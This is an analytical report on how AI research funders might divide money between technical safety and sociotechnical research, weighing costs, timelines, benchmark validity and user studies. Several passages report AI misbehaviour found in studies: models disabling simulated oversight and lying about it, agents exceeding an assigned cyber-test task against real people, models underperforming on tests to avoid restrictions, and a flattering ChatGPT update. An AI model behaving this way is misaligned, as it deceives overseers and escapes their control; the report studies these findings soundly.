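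Distances between researchers in the co-author network are better evidence. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when field labels are assigned at random. But ethics researchers are slightly less connected to one another (15.0%) than to safety researchers. At seven links, the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

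Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what 3,555 safety and ethics papers discuss, rather than who wrote them. They found that 95.4% did not engage in any depth with the other field, and that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to it. A language model scored the papers, and the researchers checked 272 by hand. Their initial agreement with the model was only fair to moderate, and it became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. Many of the papers also had no need to discuss the other field, since a method for handling noisy images, for example, can be useful without any discussion of justice.

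Only 59 papers substantially combined the two fields. About 30% of these dealt with moral reasoning, and a quarter with reward modelling, which trains a system on judgements about good and bad behaviour. None dealt with resistance to attacks, a topic of 20% of the papers that did not engage with the other field. A funder that wants joint projects could probably find applicants to study whose values a model should follow, but it might have to build up joint research on resistance to attacks almost from nothing.

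The separation matters most when one community finds problems with the other's methods. Silva and Oduro write mainly about racial harm and cite several papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. All of these papers present the problem as an ethical one. Across the 254 papers that focus on race, only three abstracts describe the harm in safety terms. A funder that supports only safety researchers could pay for such a filter without funding anyone to look for this side effect.

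### What a study costs

Bo and colleagues asked their 93 respondents to rate how much different obstacles had held them back from research with human subjects, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Concerns about careers, publication and ethics approval scored about 1. The ratings for time, money and participants did not differ significantly between disciplines, so technical researchers who want to study people seem to face similar shortages to social scientists.

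Most of the survey's respondents came through a single conference on safe and ethical AI, and only seven worked in industry. The survey had no matching questions about computational research, so it can't show whether money is scarcer for studies of people than for other work.

In the 17 interviews, researchers explained what takes time in their studies. One had to recruit several times because scammers had posed as participants. Another said that a field study, which depends on partner organisations, might take ten times as long and still be smaller.

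Two interviewees estimated research costs. A technical researcher had planned a $300,000 neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but could not run it after losing a major grant. A student who does sociotechnical research said computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. Bo and colleagues use this contrast to argue that funders should allow for the higher cost of research with human participants. But each figure is one person's estimate, and they do not say whether either includes salaries or computing.

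The lower figure almost certainly leaves out salaries. The same student said that a computational benchmark takes a few months, and a researcher's pay for that time is far more than $1,000. If a computational paper takes two researchers six months, and each costs $100,000 a year, the total is about $101,000. If the $300,000 for the neuroscience study included salaries, that study would cost about three times as much. If it excluded them, and two researchers needed 18 months, the total would be $600,000, or about six times as much. These staffing figures are guesses, but they suggest that the real ratio is much closer to five than to 300. The ratio could still grow if AI tools make computational work cheaper.

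Grants also suggest a modest gap in cost between the fields. Schmidt Sciences' $10m for 27 technical projects comes to about $370,000 each, and Britain's £4m for 20 systemic safety projects comes to about £200,000 each. One grant may pay for several papers, so the cost per study may be lower, but a funder still shouldn't expect to buy technical research for $1,000.

Cost depends more on the method than on the field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) discusses trials that test whether AI helps people do laboratory work. Researchers have to watch the participants directly to collect data and keep them safe, and the ethics review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months. Nobody could repeat such a trial for every new model. Uplift trials count as technical safety research, while the sociotechnical study of 4.2 million job applications recruited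 no participants. Technical projects that train large models can also have large computing bills.

University funding formulas tend to set costs by subject. Research England, which distributes block grants to English universities, sorts subjects into cost bands. Pinar (2019), in *It is not all about performance*, found that alternative weights would greatly change how much each subject receives. An AI funder that used subject weights would misjudge the costs of both a sociologist who analyses an existing dataset and a computer scientist who runs an uplift trial. It would do better to ask each applicant for the cost of participants, computing and staff.

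### Equal money and equal numbers of studies

Suppose a funder splits £12m equally between the two fields. It spends the technical half on computational studies at £100,000 each and the sociotechnical half on studies of people at £300,000 each. This funds 60 computational studies and 20 studies of people. To fund equal numbers, it would have to give sociotechnical research three-quarters of the money. If each study of people cost £600,000, the equal split would fund only ten of them, and sociotechnical research would need 86% of the money to match the number of computational studies.

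In practice the imbalance would be smaller, because many sociotechnical projects need no participants. If only one in ten needed them, as with the ethics papers at conferences, and the rest cost £100,000 each, the average cost would be £120,000 and the sociotechnical half of the money would fund 50 studies.

But the current mix of studies may result from high costs. In every discipline that Bo and colleagues compared, researchers valued human research more than they practised it, and one interviewee described a colleague who wanted to give up large human studies and return to benchmarks. A funder that budgets from the average cost of past studies would leave too little for the studies researchers couldn't afford.

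Marginal return is a better guide to dividing the money than equal numbers of studies, provided that the cost of each study includes the researchers' time. A field study that changes how courts use risk scores, or a good method for detecting deception, could be worth more than 20 benchmarks or surveys.

Funders can't tell from paper counts what additional money would achieve, even if papers are a good measure of success. There may be only 25 conference papers on public-sector AI because the topic is neglected, because each study takes years, or because the researchers publish in law and policy journals. More money would help in the first two cases, but might be unnecessary in the third.

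A fast-growing field may not need more money. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had links to the specialist safety organisations and funders it tracked, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The tracking missed some links and did not cover every public funder, but the figures suggest that most of the recent growth came from researchers outside those organisations. Before paying for more of the same work, a funder should find out who is paying for it now.

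## Why might technical safety deserve the larger share?

The number of technical safety papers is already growing, so a funder needs a reason to put still more money into the field. The four main arguments are that the worst harms from AI would be permanent, that rules about AI depend on technical tools, that time may be short, and that technical results are easy to check. A funder can accept any one of these without the others.

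### Irreversible harm

A company can withdraw an unfair hiring algorithm, and a court can compensate the applicants it rejected, but nobody can reverse an engineered pandemic or human extinction. Technical research should get more of the money if it makes such catastrophes less likely and if a small cut in their probability is worth more than a large cut in recoverable harms.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers both main routes to catastrophe. One is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The other is misuse, such as using AI to make biological weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

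The argument depends heavily on how much the research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. If £50m of research lowers its chance by one in 100,000, the research saves 1,000 lives on average, at £50,000 each, which is a bargain. If it lowers the chance by one in 100 million, it saves one life on average, for £50m. Nobody has measured the real figure, and critics object that a large enough imagined harm could justify almost any budget.

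Experts disagree about whether loss of control is even possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the evidence the report reviews comes from laboratories. In one study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The report concluded that systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, but it used only evidence published before December 2025.

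Since then, agents have misbehaved outside simulations. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

Catching this behaviour may also be getting harder. Developers now commonly use one AI system to review a second system's actions, and often the reasoning the second system writes while planning, so that they can block an action before it does harm. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening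 faster than the institute's researchers expected.

These results make it hard to call misbehaving agents speculative, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The institute was able to pause its riskiest tests, which people could not do after a real loss of control.

The argument also has a gap, because severe harms may not have technical remedies. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for loss of control: systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Technical research mostly addresses the first two. The third depends on whether organisations such as banks and power companies give agents access to critical systems, often under pressure from competitors. A funder persuaded by the stakes should therefore spend more on catastrophic risks, including on research into these organisations.

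### Rules that need working tests

A law against releasing dangerous models achieves little if regulators can't tell which models are dangerous. They can't reliably do so with current tests, and better tests have to come from technical research. On this view, funders should pay for technical research first because governance depends on the tools it produces.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) proposes policies that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Regulators would need tests to tell when a system has reached those levels. The paper points out that existing tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so decisions based on them need large safety margins. A regulator would therefore have to restrict some harmless models to be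 sure of catching the dangerous ones. Better tests would allow smaller margins, which would make regulation more effective and cheaper for developers.

The need for better tests is growing. Models now often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and in some experiments they scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. All three require methods that still work when a model behaves differently under observation.

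But a good tool can go unused if no institution requires it. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of their commitments were voluntary. Outside testers also need companies to give them access, which a better deception probe would not secure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, including one involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo, which tests models for a living, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It also says that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model.

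Defenders of the argument can answer that it still helps to develop a test before a parliament wants it, because requiring a test that nobody has invented will produce only paperwork. This is a fair point about rules with capability triggers. It is much weaker for other rules that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recommend, such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting and legal liability, because governments could introduce these with the tools they have.

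So the dependence runs in both directions and varies from rule to rule. This gives a funder good reason to pay for tests that a particular regulator would use, but little reason to prefer technical research in general, since plenty of interpretability work is years away from being useful for any rule.

### Short timelines

If very capable AI systems are only a few years away, research that takes longer will arrive too late to influence how people build and use them. Many technical studies need only computers and take months, while field studies of people can take years. A funder who expects rapid progress should therefore favour technical work.

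A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. It assumes that a study is useful only if it finishes before some critical point, such as the release of systems too widely used to change, and that the chance of reaching that point is the same every year. The table compares a study that takes one year with one that takes four.

| Yearly chance of reaching the critical point | One-year study finishes in time | Four-year study finishes in time | Advantage of the faster study |
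|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 2.0 times |
| 40% | 60% | 13% | 4.6 times |

To compete, a four-year study would have to be only slightly more valuable in the first row, but more than four times as valuable in the last. A funder who gave the three rows equal weight would want it to be about 1.7 times as valuable.

Forecasts don't settle which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report* considers it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow because of shortages of inputs such as data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. When the report came out in February 2026, agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and the length of those tasks had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached a little under an hour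 and a half by the end of the year. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but the slow path looks less likely than it did in February.

Even so, the model gives more weight to faster research. The study of 4.2 million job applications used existing data and recruited no participants, so it could have been quicker than many alignment projects. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues say that some technical challenges may need leaps of progress and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. A funder with short timelines should cut slow projects in both fields, including technical ones that depend on a distant breakthrough.

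Short timelines may also favour institutions, because a government can't create a competent AI regulator in a month and has to start now if the danger is near. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that governments should already be building the capacity to license exceptionally capable systems, limit their autonomy and halt their development.

The online essay *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* roughly estimates the effects of each option. Its figures imply that alignment progress is proportional to the available time multiplied by the square root of the number of trained researchers. Doubling the number of researchers therefore gives about 1.4 times as much progress, while doubling the time gives twice as much. If the extra time also allows the number of researchers to double, progress is 2.8 times as great. To match that with money alone, the world would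 have to increase alignment spending eightfold, from the essay's estimate of $0.2bn a year to $1.6bn.

The square root is a guess, and the essay calls the model a "spherical cow". Even so, the model shows that someone who believes in short timelines has to argue that buying time is politically infeasible. The essay leans toward that view because it estimates that a long enough delay would cost technology companies about $5tn and require both the United States and China to give up their race.

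Fox (2025) also makes the case for funding alignment research in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*. He argues that strict regulation is unlikely because the public pays little attention and governments fear falling behind, while alignment research is cheap and hard to politicise. He roughly estimates that the world spends less than $400m a year on it, including a generous margin of error. Spending would rise almost tenfold, by his estimate, if 11 countries that have or plan AI safety institutes redirected 1% of their public research budgets to alignment.

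However, Fox compares alignment research with regulation, while a research funder chooses between technical and sociotechnical research. A foundation can pay lawyers to draft emergency licensing rules before any parliament is willing to pass them, just as it can pay for a test that no regulator yet requires. If a crisis changes the politics, as Fox expects, both the rules and the test will be useful, and the rules may be ready first.

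### Problems that can be checked

Technical problems are often easier to state precisely than social ones. For example, researchers can test whether a probe detects deception in cases it has not seen before. Another laboratory can repeat that test, but nobody can repeat the arrival of chatbots in a country's schools to check a study of its effects. If funders can see which technical projects succeed, they can stop paying for failures, so the same money should produce more progress.

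This argument requires safety benchmarks that measure safety rather than general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether they do, using 26 chat models. It combined the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method. That score captured about 71% of the variation between models. The paper then compared how each safety benchmark ranked the models with their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

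| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
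| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. A developer could improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then announce the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

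The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 0.70 among base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chat assistants. So extra safety training by the companies with the most capable models can't be the whole explanation.

The result matters to funders in two ways. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, because researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when a funder pays for safety. Also, a property that improves whenever models get bigger will probably improve without a grant, so funding work on it adds little, even if the property is very important.

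Later studies found further problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's behaviour from unsafe ones. Its main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

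Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it is bad at the task.

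Benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing often disagree too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported measure of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The problem is partly that designing a safety test requires judging what counts as harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is far better than GPT-2 at most tasks but might count as less safe because it could produce a weapon design.

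*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers a better measure by separating honesty (whether a model's statements stay consistent with its beliefs under pressure) from accuracy (whether those beliefs are true). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). None was honest in more than 46% of cases. A grant that improved honesty on this test would therefore achieve something that bigger models don't provide by themselves. Targeted work can also succeed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than growth in capability alone would predict.

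Outsiders could find these faults by rerunning the tests, which also counts in the field's favour. Few areas of social research get checked so quickly. But the contrast with sociotechnical work is smaller than this argument implies, since the Danish study of recruiters produced selection rates that are as exact as any benchmark score and arguably closer to the harm in question.

Fox accepts that alignment may be impossible for superhuman AI, but adds that even a failed effort would be useful, because policymakers would need to know if a major attempt got nowhere. This requires tests that can show failure. A funder could ask applicants to report how their chosen measure correlates with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for all new safety benchmarks, and turn down those whose measure would rise anyway as models became more capable.

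### Safety work that speeds up AI

Technical safety research can also make AI more powerful, which would offset some of its benefit. For example, a standard alignment method trains models to give answers people prefer, and people prefer clever answers. Scalable oversight aims to supervise AI systems whose work humans can't fully check, but Ren and colleagues argue that many of its methods are repackaged ways of improving performance, particularly in mathematics.

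Correlations between safety and capability scores don't show how much any safety method has accelerated AI, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. The risk of accelerating AI clearly differs between projects. Resistance to jailbreaks had no positive correlation with capability, and removing a model's knowledge of pathogens makes it less capable by design. Scalable oversight and preference training are more doubtful, and companies may be readier to fund them because they are more useful commercially. A public funder that wants to favour technical safety therefore has a stronger case for funding the jailbreak and pathogen work.

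### The one-third proposal

The best-known budget figure in this debate comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, a group that includes three Turing Award winners. They call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications at the time were about safety.

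A third of UKRI's £1,584m AI programme would be £528m over four years, more than twice the AI Security Institute's basic budget for the same period. But the proposal concerns the balance between safety and capabilities, and it specifies no split between technical safety and sociotechnical research. UKRI could meet it by spending all £528m on interpretability, or by spending most of it on bias and risks to society.

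Six of the nine research needs the paper lists are plainly technical under the main-question rule, including robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other three are inclusive AI development, the assessment of risk in its social context, and resilience against AI-enabled threats. The paper doesn't rank the nine or give any of them a budget, and a single large field study or training run could cost more than the work in several other areas combined.

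## Why might sociotechnical research deserve the larger share?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' list is mostly about AI systems themselves. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued for emphasizing sociotechnical research instead. They thought the prevailing technical agenda was too narrow to limit the dangers of advanced AI. At the time, Britain was putting £100m into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Others have since added arguments of widely varying strength about present harms, missing evidence and democratic control.

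### Harm depends on use

A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that the model writing the message has no access to the web page behind the link, so a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. If safety depends this much on context, research on models alone will miss much of what makes them harmful, and a funder should pay for research on the context.

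The last step of this argument is too quick, because a defence outside the model isn't necessarily sociotechnical research. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred defences against phishing, for example, are email scanners and lists of blocked websites, which are ordinary security engineering.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), written by a team at Google DeepMind, divides testing into three levels. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong, a human-interaction test measures whether people believe its errors, and a systemic-impact test measures whether trust in the media falls. The team reviewed the tests that existed in October 2023 and found that most covered only capability.

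A model can do well on a capability test and still not help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors write ten medical scenarios and four others list the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Given the full scenario, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to assess the scenarios using either one of the models or any other source they liked. People using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

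The knowledge got lost in the conversations between people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often omitted it from their final answer. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

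Cheaper tests would not have predicted how real users would do with these models. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Simulated patients got better results than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a developer would have to test them with people again to find out.

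A similar gap affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that had done well in automated tests and pleased a small group of trial users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

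The same episode also supports a good objection, because the fault lay in the model. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable, and it fixed the problem by restoring the previous version. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they want models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material in any context. Their phishing example is also dated, because an agent might now build the malicious web page as well as write the email, which would give it context that a chatbot lacked in 2024.

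For flattery and medical advice, defenders of sociotechnical research can rightly say that only studies with people revealed the fault, wherever it lay. This defense is less convincing for a model that hides its abilities during tests, because a study of its users would probably find nothing. The argument therefore supports trials with users before release, but gives little reason to prefer sociotechnical research for dangers that don't arise through a model's interactions with users.

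### Present harms and who bears them

AI has already caused some harms, and Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) review several well-known cases in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges. Such harms fall mostly on people who were already at a disadvantage, so a funder who cares about fairness as well as total harm should give extra weight to preventing them.

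Many who make this argument add that talk of extinction draws money away from work on present harms. The evidence for this is thin. Karthikeyan and Boudourides assert that speculative narratives shape funding priorities, but their main subject is the debate about robot rights. Lazar and Nelson noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. That fits the claim, but technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps and questions each one. For example, the success of ChatGPT could explain both the warnings about extinction and the investment in AI that critics attribute to those warnings.

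Experiments on public opinion, however, provide little evidence that warnings about AI as a threat to humanity distract people from its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

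A funder's board may react differently from a survey panel, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding among the questions this result leaves open. Conference paper counts offer a little more evidence. Ethics papers roughly kept their share of the total while the number of safety papers grew rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with safety work displacing ethics work on a large scale.

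Within a fixed budget, every pound for one field is a pound less for the other, but a funder still has to judge which use of the money would do more good. The case for funding research on present harms is weaker where those harms are already well documented, as many are. ProPublica journalists exposed racial disparities in COMPAS risk scores in 2016, and one more study showing that such scores can be biased would add little.

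Researchers know much less about remedies, though. The Danish hiring study suggests having recruiters keep searching for themselves instead of relying on the algorithm's list.

### What governments don't know about people

A government that wants to regulate companion chatbots needs to know whether they make people dependent. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows how precisely an experiment can address this. The team, mostly from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Such behavior includes showing emotion and claiming personal experiences. The researchers multiplied this direction by a number, λ, and added it to the model's activity.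 The model was warmest at λ = 1, coldest at λ = −1 and unchanged at 0, so they could vary the dose as in a drug trial.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale of how engaging people found the model, the relationship-seeking versions began 11 points ahead of the cold ones, but their lead had shrunk to 4 by the twentieth session. Yet people felt sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by 6 points on average, and this sign of attachment grew over the month. Most effects peaked at λ = 0.5, where λ measures how relationship-seeking a model is. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28.

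These results don't justify assuming either that a chatbot is good for people because they enjoy it at first, as a company might, or that it makes the average user ill, as a regulator might. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely over a month at this level of use. But a vulnerable minority could still be harmed. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more will come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

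Experiments can also correct assumptions about manipulation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using a bigger model mattered less. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate. A law that covered only the largest models would miss much of the danger, because someone could train a smaller one to persuade. The experiments don't show how many voters would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

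Effects on jobs are harder to establish because researchers can't run a randomized experiment on a whole economy. Weidinger and colleagues warn that systemic effects are difficult to measure in complex, noisy settings, and suggest starting with forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies. A firm can measure whether AI makes its staff faster, but not whether its rivals then hire fewer people. Studying that requires years of records covering whole industries, like the data that Britain's AI Economics Institute plans to collect.

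Research on officials faces a different obstacle, which is access to records. ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores with what defendants later did, which shows how often the scores were wrong but not how far judges followed them. The harm from a biased score depends on how far judges follow it, and even a slight bias could lengthen thousands of sentences if they always defer to the score. To measure this, researchers need court records that show both the score and the decision, and courts have to agree to share them.

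A funder might still object that models change faster than trials finish. Bean and colleagues published their results in February 2026, long after newer models had overtaken the ones they tested. Kirk and colleagues varied a trait instead of comparing products, so their design should stay useful for longer. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same trait and found it was getting stronger. Researchers could score a new model the same way and roughly predict its effects, provided people respond to the trait similarly when the model is more capable.

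### Who should set the agenda?

Taxpayers fund public research and live with its results, so they should have a say in its aims. Critics think too few people chose the current technical safety agenda. Researchers at the AI Now Institute (2025), writing about military AI, accuse companies and safety organisations of deciding, in place of democratic institutions, which risks are acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence on whether language models increase biological risks came from groups with a handful of funders. Those funders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good.

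If the public had more influence over funding, money might well shift towards research on present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants rated immediate harms from AI as more likely than existential ones and about equally serious. But they gave no opinion on how to spend research money, and someone may worry most about losing a job while believing that research can do more about pandemics. Extinction would also affect everyone, including future generations, who can't be surveyed. And because sociotechnical researchers are academics, funding them doesn't by itself give the public any influence.

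A funder could meet these objections by having a panel of citizens rank the harms and specialists from both fields propose ways to reduce them. The panel would need good information. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the study of 4.2 million job applications, spoke about a related need at a Stanford workshop in 2023. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he suggested that outsiders need to see more of how companies develop models before they can tell where public input would matter. The panel might favour technical work, so the argument from legitimacy supports this way of choosing more than it supports any particular share.

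### Turning findings into rules and products

Critics of sociotechnical research complain that engineers and lawmakers can't easily use its findings. Fairness in risk scores is a good example. Suppose a court uses a score for two groups of defendants, and more people in the first group would reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
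| Rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and would reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Rated high risk but would not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Wrongly rated, as a share of those who would not reoffend | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60% of the people rated high-risk would reoffend, and the score identifies 60% of future reoffenders. It treats the groups equally by those two measures, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in the other group. Mathematicians have proved that no programmer can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness when the groups' underlying rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

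A proof that somebody has to choose is still useful to lawmakers. In 2023 New York City began requiring employers to commission a yearly bias audit of any automated hiring tool they use. The city chose one measure, the ratio between groups' selection rates, much like the ratio in the Danish study.

The quality of the evidence is uneven, even in large trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to kinds of conversation, not to amounts of use. Although the analysis adjusted for initial loneliness, something else in people's lives could have caused both the loneliness and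 the heavy use. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study couldn't show what would have happened without one.

A comparison group can change a study's conclusion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. The paper also describes an audit that found manipulative farewell messages, such as appeals to guilt, in five of six companion apps. Someone could cite either study alone to support a confident policy. Technical benchmarks also conflict, so in both fields funders have to choose studies by their design.

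Research on emotional reliance has already changed ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company built on its earlier work to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations about reliance found 42% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

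These figures measure how the model behaves. Across the mental-health reviews, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Finding out whether users became less lonely would require another trial, which a company has little incentive to run.

The risk that a later government will cut funding is a harder problem. The United States ended grants for research on discrimination and misinformation, and a long field study that loses its funding halfway through may produce nothing. A government that expects to lose office soon might reasonably avoid starting one. A foundation could reasonably decide to fund one, because its grants make more difference where the state has withdrawn.

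### Projects that need both

Some researchers reject the choice between the two fields. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found much safety work on practical faults in current systems, most often errors caused by noisy or unusual data. They conclude that the field should welcome people with many concerns, not only those who fear extinction. Their method partly explains the finding. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and excluded papers specific to one area of application, which would rule out much research on courts or hiring. The review is a good argument against equating safety with preventing extinction, but it does not settle how to combine social and technical research.

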